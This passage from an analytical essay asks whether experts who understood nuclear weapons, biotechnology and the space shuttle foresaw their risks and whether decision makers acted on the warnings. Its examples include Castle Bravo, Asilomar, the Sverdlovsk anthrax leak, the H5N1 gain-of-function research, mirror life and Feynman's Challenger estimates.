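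In June, a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, called for international control as the only way to stop an arms race, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. *The Franck Report* (1945) estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight or ten to draw level. It calculated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy 500 square miles of cities and industry, and suggested spreading out America's factories and people if no agreement was possible. It also suggested showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan.

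In September, after the war had ended, Stimson warned Truman again. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he predicted "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" unless the United States brought the Soviet Union into a partnership. He proposed offering to stop work on the bomb if the Soviets and the British did the same. He thought the Soviets would need four to twenty years to build their own, and they tested one in August 1949, just under four years later.

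These were good forecasts, and they reached the people in charge. A record of a conversation in September 1944 shows that Churchill and Roosevelt had already rejected telling the world about the bomb in order to control it by agreement. Churchill passed the record on in 1945 in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. According to Ord, the physicist Niels Bohr had won Roosevelt over to a plan to share the project with the Soviets, but Churchill blocked it. The United States proposed international control at the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms.

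Understanding the danger of an arms race therefore did little to prevent one. This is partly because a race gives each side a motive to go faster, and partly because people can see a weapon as terrible and still want to use it. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) recalled that everyone understood their terrible responsibility, but that he never heard a president or any other responsible member of the government suggest that they should not use atomic energy in war.

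### Experts who disagreed about the hydrogen bomb

In response to the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the country should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In their October 1949 report, the eight members present gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but all advised against it.

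They did so for different reasons. Six wrote that the United States should never build such a weapon because it might become a weapon of genocide and the radioactivity from even a few very large bombs might have global effects. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and they understood the physics about as well as the committee did. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that the bomb's danger lay in human behaviour and not in its physics, and Fermi would probably have agreed. The scientists disagreed about how the Soviets would behave and whether it could ever be right to own such a weapon, and knowing more about fusion doesn't help much with either question.

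In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The people who understood the technology best disagreed about what to do with it, whereas the hopeful argument tends to depend on such people agreeing.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Pierce (2024), in *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, quotes a planned yield of 6 megatons (million tons of TNT) and an actual yield of 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at 5 to 6 megatons, and Ord puts it at 5.

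The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion. But a fast enough neutron can break a lithium-7 nucleus into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The lithium-7 released more energy than the lithium-6, according to Ord, and it later became the main ingredient in American hydrogen bombs.

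The people who knew the most about this weapon misjudged its power, so even the first premise of the hopeful argument held only partly for them. But that mistake explains only part of the disaster. *The Bravo Accident* reports that the low winds had turned light and variable by midnight before the test, which made fallout more likely to land in the wrong place. The task force downgraded the weather outlook to unfavourable, ordered its ships 50 miles further out to sea, and went ahead with the test.

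The fallout reached 239 Marshallese on three atolls, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The bigger explosion spread it over a much larger area, but the officers in charge already knew that it might drift off course, and they took precautions for their own ships.

The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes the worldwide outrage that followed the test and the pressure to ban nuclear testing. The sight of fallout victims did more to bring about a ban than fourteen years of technical warnings. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

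### Fire and smoke

For more than half a century, US planners who estimated what nuclear weapons would destroy counted blast damage but left out fire damage. Yet every American air force officer must have known that bombing starts fires, since American incendiary raids had burned Tokyo in 1945 and fire destroyed much of Hiroshima a few months later. Lynn Eden, a historian and sociologist, set out to explain the omission in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

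Her explanation starts in the Second World War, when the air force wanted to destroy particular factories and other targets with high explosives, so its analysts learned to predict blast. After the war they had the data, methods and staff to predict the blast from nuclear weapons too, so they improved those methods further. They thought fire depended too much on weather and building materials to be predictable, so they did little to study it. A small group of researchers eventually showed that the fires from large weapons are predictable and often do far more damage than the blast.

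Omitting fire damage mattered more as bombs became more powerful. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage rises roughly with the cube root of a bomb's yield, while the distance at which heat can start fires in clear air rises roughly with the square root. A bomb with 1,000 times the yield therefore damages about 100 times the area by blast, but can start fires across about 1,000 times the area. Haze reduces the second figure, but a method that counts only blast and works tolerably for a small atomic bomb can still miss most of the destruction from a hydrogen bomb.

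The planners had a reasonable defence for leaving out fire, since an officer who must be certain of destroying a missile base has good reason to count only the damage that is sure to happen. That estimate is conservative about whether the target will be destroyed, but it understates how many people would die and leads planners to ask for more bombs than they need. Ord describes a similar ambiguity in the word "conservative" when Fermi and Leo Szilard argued in 1939 about whether to keep quiet about the chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions.

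Planners who left out fire also had no reason to study smoke. In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests might put enough smoke into the air to block much of the sunlight. In December 1983, Richard Turco and four colleagues calculated that the land under the smoke could cool drastically, and called the result *nuclear winter*. Crops might then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

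The United States and the Soviet Union had owned hydrogen bombs for about thirty years when researchers, most of whom studied atmospheres rather than weapons, noticed that nuclear war could cool the climate. Several later models in the 1980s produced milder cooling, but some from this century again show severe and lasting effects. Ord writes that nobody knows exactly how bad the cooling would be or how long it would last. The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of such cooling strengthened the case for deterring nuclear war, which was already its policy.

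### Weapons that always work and never go off by mistake

In 1940, Frisch and Peierls considered the risk of accidents. A piece of uranium-235 below the critical size cannot explode, so they proposed carrying the bomb in two parts, a few inches apart. That precaution suited one simple bomb in a crate, but by the late 1950s American bombers were flying with complete hydrogen bombs on board so that a surprise attack could not destroy the bombers on the ground.

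The armed forces wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the *always/never dilemma*, because most measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. Suppose a lock stops a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a bomb, but fails to open once in every hundred legitimate attempts. A general with 1,000 bombs would be unable to use about ten in a war, and might well prefer to trust the guards.

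In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro. One went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear blast.

The electronic locks, called *permissive action links*, came from worry that people might use the weapons without authorization. In 1960, members of Congress and the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew toured NATO bases in Europe. They found aircraft from allied air forces carrying American nuclear bombs, sometimes with only one young American sentry to stop anyone from taking off. Agnew asked engineers at Sandia whether they could build a lock. President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons with NATO forces in June 1962.

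The rest of the arsenal took much longer to get locks. Military commanders worried that a lock might fail or that a code might not arrive in time, and American missile submarines had no comparable device until the 1990s. The navy had a practical reason to resist, because submarines are hard to reach by radio, especially after an attack. Still, the government first locked the weapons it feared foreigners might misuse, and left until last those for which a lock would have meant distrusting its own crews. This fits the suspicion that officials look harder for risks in how other people handle weapons than in how they handle their own.

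### Two theories of safety

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the record of American nuclear forces to compare two theories. *High reliability theory* holds that organisations can run very dangerous systems safely if their leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. *Normal accidents theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and that leave people little time to step in when something goes wrong. Backups can increase the danger by adding more parts that can interact.

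Sagan found a long series of close calls in American nuclear forces, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. These forces should have been an easy case for high reliability theory, because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes. On one night of the crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

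The crash of another B-52 near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 better illustrates the trouble with backups. The aircraft was there to watch Thule's early-warning radar station, so that if the station went silent, commanders could tell an attack from a broken cable. It was also carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed into the station and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft at once, with signs of a nuclear explosion, as in a real attack. The air force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air soon after the crash.

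Sagan concluded that the evidence supported normal accidents theory more strongly, though he had expected the opposite. A defender of high reliability theory can reply that something or someone stopped the accident in each of these cases, and that the officer at Volk Field did what a reliable organisation needs its members to do.

### Eight risks compared

The table shows the number of years after March 1940, when Frisch and Peierls described the power of the bomb. It uses the dates of the earliest clear surviving warnings, and somebody may have had the same thought earlier.

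| Risk | From use or failure | Who saw it, and when | Years after 1940 | What moved decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Both | Two physicists in Britain, 1940 | 0 | Victims of the 1954 test and the protests that followed |
| Accidental detonation | Failure | The same two physicists, 1940 | 0 | Crashes of bombers |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Failure | The bomb's designers, 1942 | 2 | The designers' own alarm |
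| Arms race | Use | Bohr by 1944, Stimson and the Chicago scientists by 1945 | 4–5 | Fear of falling behind, which made them race |
| Yield far above the prediction | Failure | Nobody before the test in 1954 | 14 | The test itself |
| Use without authority | Both | Members of Congress and a weapons physicist, 1960 | 20 | A visit to bases in Europe |
| Fire damage left out of war plans | Use | Plain to see in 1945, but planners left it out | 5 | Very little, for decades |
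| Nuclear winter | Failure | Atmospheric scientists, 1982–83 | 42–43 | No clear change in war plans |

The risks that people saw within two years all concerned nuclear physics, such as where the radioactive material goes, when a lump of uranium explodes and how hot the air gets. The people who understood the bomb's power were physicists, so these questions were close to their work. Bravo's yield was also a matter of nuclear physics, so working in the right field did not guarantee that they would foresee a risk. Other people later raised most of the risks that depended on how cities burn, how smoke moves or how a tired sentry behaves.

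Decision makers heard about the arms race early and did little to stop it, but they took ignition very seriously. The table therefore does not show that they ignored risks from failure in favour of risks from use. Nuclear weapons are also only one technology, and their fame may make them atypical.

### Understanding or luck

As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident or started a nuclear war by mistake. An official could reasonably argue from this record that the owners of these weapons must have understood the risks well enough. This argument is the best reply to the long list of omissions and close calls, though it is stronger for accidental explosions than for accidental war.

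In the crash at Thule, the ordinary explosives in all four hydrogen bombs went off. In another crash, near the Spanish village of Palomares in 1966, the explosives in two more did. Both accidents scattered plutonium, but neither caused a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon needs its explosives to squeeze the core evenly from all sides, and the designers had arranged them so that a detonation starting at a single point would squeeze it too unevenly to work. Six successes would be weak evidence if nobody had expected them, but these show that the designers understood the danger, because they had identified it, designed against it and predicted the result.

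The weapon in the Goldsboro accident was supposed to have several independent safeguards, and by Jones's account only one, a switch, worked. The engineers deserve credit for that switch, but they had not meant to depend on it alone.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is harder to interpret. If the chance of one had been 1% in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been about 46% (0.99^77). At 0.1% a year it would have been 93%, and at 3%, about 10%. The record is therefore decent evidence against a risk as high as 3%. But it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, which is far too little to settle which is closer to the truth, although a 1% risk would make such a war ten times as likely in any coming year.

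Close calls have to serve as the evidence instead, and people interpret them differently. When an officer stops an aircraft on the runway, one safeguard has worked, but the earlier ones have failed. What a close call shows about the risk depends largely on whether the last safeguard was there by design. The switch in the Goldsboro bomb was designed as a safeguard, but the designers of the alarm system at Volk Field had not planned for an officer to stop aircraft with a car.

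## What biologists and governments understood of the risks of biotechnology

Unlike the physicists who built the first atomic bombs in secret for a government at war, the biologists who learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s mostly worked in universities and published their findings. They were therefore free to warn about the dangers of their own work, and some did. Around the same time, the United States and the Soviet Union were deciding whether to keep making biological weapons, and within about two years they had reached opposite decisions.

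### A pause in gene splicing

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the usual method, researchers join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides.

In June 1971, Robert Pollack, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned the Stanford molecular biologist Paul Berg about an experiment Berg was planning. Berg wanted to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack urged him not to, because he feared a disaster if a virus that laboratories were handling turned out to cause cancer in people. Some months later, Berg agreed to postpone the experiment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

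Other biologists with the same skills were ready to go ahead. By 1973, word had spread of a method for joining almost any two kinds of DNA. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some scientists who wrote to ask for plasmids were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, which shocked him.

Berg then headed a National Academy of Sciences committee, which published an open letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method, signed the letter, although a pause would delay research in their own field.

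The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that every experiment needed containment, matched as closely as possible to its estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, which meant using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. With these rules in place, the scientists partly lifted the ban.

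Biotechnology is one of the better cases for the hopeful argument. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicts that the new methods will "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology" and discusses how to deal with their potential hazards. The scientists could also put pressure on reluctant colleagues, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines.

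The feared hazards of recombinant DNA never appeared. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that a few years of experience showed the dangers to be minimal, as many scientists had expected. Containment may have helped. But the NIH relaxed its rules and the method spread to laboratories around the world without causing any known epidemic, so the risk was probably small all along. The scientists had considered how likely a disaster was, but at first they overestimated it.

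Biologists may have overestimated the risks of biotechnology because few of them had studied how germs spread. Much of the early work was done by biochemists, who had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists. In The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, a former medical microbiologist complained in 1977 that epidemiology and evolution were "grossly underrepresented" in the debate. A laboratory strain usually competes badly with the bacteria already living in a person's gut, and people who study epidemics were better placed to say so than people who study molecules. The mistake slowed research only modestly, delaying two types of experiment by about seven months and making others more cumbersome for a few years.

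The Asilomar organisers also left out deliberate misuse. They knew that biological warfare worried many attendees, but they ruled the subject out because they expected it to provoke an alarmist reaction, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Their stated reason was that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The convention had not yet come into force, and the Soviet Union, a signatory, was already planning to use the new methods to make weapons.

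Biological weapons were on the agenda when scientists met again for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2025).

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, just as the American programme had reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. In a top-secret summary that October, the National Security Council staff noted that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. They also described the agents as relatively uncontrollable and unreliable, because nobody could be confident of confining their effects even to a large target area.

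The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. They were also a poor response to a biological attack, since it would take time to notice the attack, strike back and wait for the enemy to fall ill. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces) opposed keeping a full capability.

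Officials recognised the danger of biological weapons and the country gave them up, as the hopeful argument predicts, but officials' low opinion of the weapons' strategic value probably mattered at least as much. Nerve agents are also very lethal, but they act quickly and suit a battlefield, so commanders could imagine using them. According to the summary, the Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended keeping chemical weapons for retaliation and limiting biological work to defensive research.

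The danger of biological weapons is hard to separate from their low strategic value. A weapon that might infect one's own troops is less useful in war, so officials who took that risk seriously had a military reason to think the weapon useless. According to the summary, biological weapons were also relatively inexpensive, and virtually any industrial nation could produce them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to the government at the time that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain from encouraging others to copy a cheap weapon.

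### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. It signed the convention banning these weapons a few months later but went on developing them in secret for about two decades. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities, with enough reserve capacity to begin producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

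Many Soviet leaders seem not to have prized biological weapons much, which makes it less likely that they overlooked the danger because they valued the weapons. The programme had stagnated by the late 1960s, and a faction in the defence ministry thought that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. American officials thought roughly the same of their own biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the Soviet programme's revival largely to Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant biochemist who advised the Politburo.

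Ovchinnikov probably wanted money for biology. Soviet genetics was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose theories were incompatible with it. Several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain political power and funding. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

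Soviet leaders had little chance to check the case for the germ weapons programme. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, and the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Very few officials had the clearance to know what the programme was doing. The leaders therefore heard about the technology's strategic value mainly from people who stood to gain by promoting it.

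The programme's managers had plenty of evidence that germs escape. In 1937, a researcher named Abram Berlin caught plague during a vaccine experiment, travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms and infected two other people. All three died. The Kremlin decided the institute was endangering the capital and ordered it moved to an island in a lake. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus from an open-air weapons test drifted to a research ship and infected a scientist, who carried it back to port, where several people died.

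The worst known accident happened in April 1979, at a military plant that produced anthrax spores in Sverdlovsk. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours before anyone replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, report at least 66 deaths, human cases up to 4 km away and animal cases up to 50 km away. Nobody knows the full number, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

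Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. Meselson later led an investigation. Its report, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the plant. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

An honest inquiry could have shown other plants what to fix. Instead, the government moved production to Kazakhstan and continued to blame tainted meat for more than a decade. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes an internal memo of January 1990 in which the defence minister still insisted that there had been no accident at the compound. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another and to President Mikhail Gorbachev, as well as to the world. A leader who is misled in this way can know exactly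 what anthrax does without knowing how often it leaks.

### A dispute among flu researchers

Scientists with much the same knowledge argued in public over H5N1 bird flu, so secrecy does not explain their disagreement. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had made the virus able to spread between mammals. They argued that governments needed to know whether this could happen in nature.

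In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the two journals to leave out key details, in case somebody copied the work. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in the research, which lasted about a year. In March, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, but only 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

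The argument then shifted toward accidents. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories would start one every 100 to 1,000 years on average. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had much better safeguards than they had assumed, and his figures implied billions of years between pandemics.

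Those estimates differ by a factor of at least a million, mainly because the two sides disagreed about what evidence to use. Average infection rates may include data from careless laboratories, but a list of one laboratory's safeguards omits mistakes nobody there has thought of. Fouchier also had a research programme to defend. Lipsitch and Inglesby had less to lose from a ban, although that doesn't make their estimate right.

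In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and similar viruses more dangerous. The pause followed a series of accidents in the government's own laboratories that year, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process.

### Biologists who had not considered misuse

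Many biologists seem to have given little thought to how someone might misuse their results. From 2004, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, academics at British universities, ran discussion seminars that eventually reached more than 2,000 life scientists in over a dozen countries. They found little sign that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat or thought their own research might contribute to it. Few knew much about the Biological Weapons Convention. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports similar findings from countries including the United States, Kenya and Ukraine.

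An American survey suggests more awareness. In 2009, the US National Research Council published a survey of 10,000 life scientists, approached through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, of whom nearly 2,000 replied. On average, respondents put the chance of a bioterrorist attack somewhere in the world within five years at about 50%. Around 15% had changed their behaviour because of worries about misuse, for example by avoiding a project or a collaborator. But scientists who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were still recent.

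Biologists' training may partly shape which risks they worry about. In *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey of life scientists, 70% had received training on laboratory accidents, but only 13% on deliberate misuse. Biologists also deal with spills and broken gloves at work, but not with enemies. Officials who focus on a rival's use of AI tend to overlook accidents, because security ministers seldom deal with them.

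Biologists' awareness of misuse also varied with the kind of work they did. In a Swiss study, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, scientists who worked with dangerous agents such as flu viruses were the most aware, and some discussed misuse regularly in their laboratories. Participants thought awareness was low elsewhere, even among biosafety officers and institute managers.

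Journals were no better prepared. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that responded had a written policy on *dual-use* papers, which report research that could be used for harm as well as good. One editor had reviewed such papers without having heard the term.

Low awareness of the risks is not necessarily negligence, because most biology may be of little use to a terrorist. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that the United States spent billions of extra dollars on biodefence research after 2001, yet people kept citing the same few worrying experiments. Such experiments may be rare, or reviewers may have missed others because they had no agreed way to weigh benefits against harms.

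### A warning from researchers who had wanted to build mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A *mirror bacterium* would reverse both. Nobody has built one, but some researchers had long hoped to. In December 2024, several of them joined a warning against doing so, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024).

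Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium or miss it. In experiments, mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many organisms that eat bacteria might not eat them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that built-in safeguards would solve the problem, because somebody could later engineer a version without them.

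People who knew how mirror bacteria might be built concluded that they would be too dangerous, which seems to support the hopeful argument strongly. But most of the 38 authors were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and changed their minds after a detailed analysis by a group that included immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists. A few people had raised the danger before, but nobody had studied it thoroughly. The hopeful argument's third premise, that people ask how probable a failure is, held only after a long delay.

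The researchers also lost fairly little by giving up mirror bacteria. They saw few benefits that chemists could not get by other means, and they recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. As far as anyone knows, no company was selling it and no government was racing to develop it.

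The warning has had some effect. Katarzyna Adamala, its first author, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. In 2025, scientists and policymakers discussed the risks at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Few researchers defended building a mirror bacterium. Some wanted to limit research that could be a step towards one, while others feared that such limits would mean losing useful medicines.

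Warnings about mirror bacteria may overestimate the danger, as scientists' 1974 warnings about recombinant bacteria did. Biologists were able to correct the earlier overestimate by working with recombinant bacteria under containment and gradually relaxing the rules. Doing the same with mirror bacteria would be reckless, because a single escape could be irreversible.

### Where understanding brought caution

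Personal danger seems to make people cautious mainly when they have the power to act. The scientists at Asilomar would have been among the first to catch anything that escaped from their laboratories. Soviet laboratory workers faced the same danger but did not set policy. When plague reached Moscow in 1937, it endangered the policymakers themselves, and they ordered the institute to move. The anthrax outbreak of 1979 killed people about 1,400 km from the Kremlin, and the programme continued.

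Financial incentives often discouraged caution. Ovchinnikov had a better chance of getting funding by offering a weapon, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror life had no product to protect. At the time of Asilomar, the big profits from recombinant DNA were still to come. After the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own patents on publicly funded research, venture capital poured into biotechnology. According to the South Seattle Emerald, researchers stopped discussing their work openly for fear that a competitor would get there first, and Asilomar probably could not be repeated today. AI companies have far more money at stake than Berg and his colleagues did.

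Knowledge of the hazard itself affected how accurately people estimated the risk more than whether they worried about it. Berg's colleagues knew little about epidemics when they became cautious, and they overestimated the danger. The mirror-life group became cautious only after consulting people who knew about immunity and ecology. With H5N1, even people who had studied the hazard could not agree on its probability, because there was no good record of such accidents.

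Open work let outsiders challenge the estimates in all three cases, but caution did not require openness. Nixon's officials worked from a top-secret paper that frankly described the faults of biological weapons to a president who could act on them. Soviet officials also worked in secret, but they concealed accidents even from one another. The American officials also had an easier decision, because they were giving up a weapon that most of them thought they could do without.

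## The space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the choice of cases

The worst nuclear and biological accidents that people feared have not happened, so it is hard to tell whose estimates were right. Estimates for the space shuttle and the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis are easier to judge, because in both cases people gave numerical chances of failure before the failures happened.

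### Estimates for the space shuttle

The shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters had let hot gas escape. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

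The shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and Scientific American counts two that ended in disaster, or about one in 68. That rate is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and far from the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

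The comparison makes the engineers look slightly better than they should, because Feynman collected their figures after the accident. They also disagreed about the risk from the main engines alone. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of a failure at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. No engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle, which is consistent with both Rocketdyne's estimate and Marshall's.

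NASA had higher estimates before the accident. It needed safety studies because it planned to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium, which an explosion could scatter. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, recounts that the first study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. NASA set this record aside and assumed a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that NASA had no quantitative justification for those figures and thought the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and arrived at 1 in 100,000.

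### How the managers came to believe their number

NASA had once taken such calculations more seriously. During the Apollo programme, an analysis put the chance of success at less than 5%. According to Jones, NASA's administrator thought that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and discontinued the work. Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon six times, which made the decision look wise. NASA's leaders had asked how likely failure was, as the hopeful argument would lead us to expect, but they stopped asking because they disliked the answer.

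Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. The first explanation is plausible because, as Jones describes it, the programme was often threatened with cancellation and won support by promising cheap and frequent flights.

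But Feynman also showed how a manager could sincerely believe that the shuttle was safe. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, once to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

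Managers nevertheless counted each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%, so those successes gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate to the engineers'.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people get so used to a warning sign that it stops worrying them. According to Jones, Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but found that they had mostly followed them. Replacing the managers would therefore not fix the problem, as it might if they had been dishonest.

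NASA did better with the shuttle's flight software, where it looked hard for failures because it gave a separate group the job of finding them. The group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any mistake it found as serious. Feynman thought this system of checking was of the highest quality, although managers had begun to suggest cutting back the tests.

Even a careful estimate of the shuttle's risk would probably have been too low. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) calculates that the real risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. It draws on *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used 30 years of flight experience to calculate that the risk was 1 in 12 on the first flight and fell little over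 the first 25.

That figure may be too high. If the risk was 1 in 12 on every early flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was only 12%. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may give too much weight to the ways both shuttles failed because the people who built it knew about them.

### Mortgages that default together

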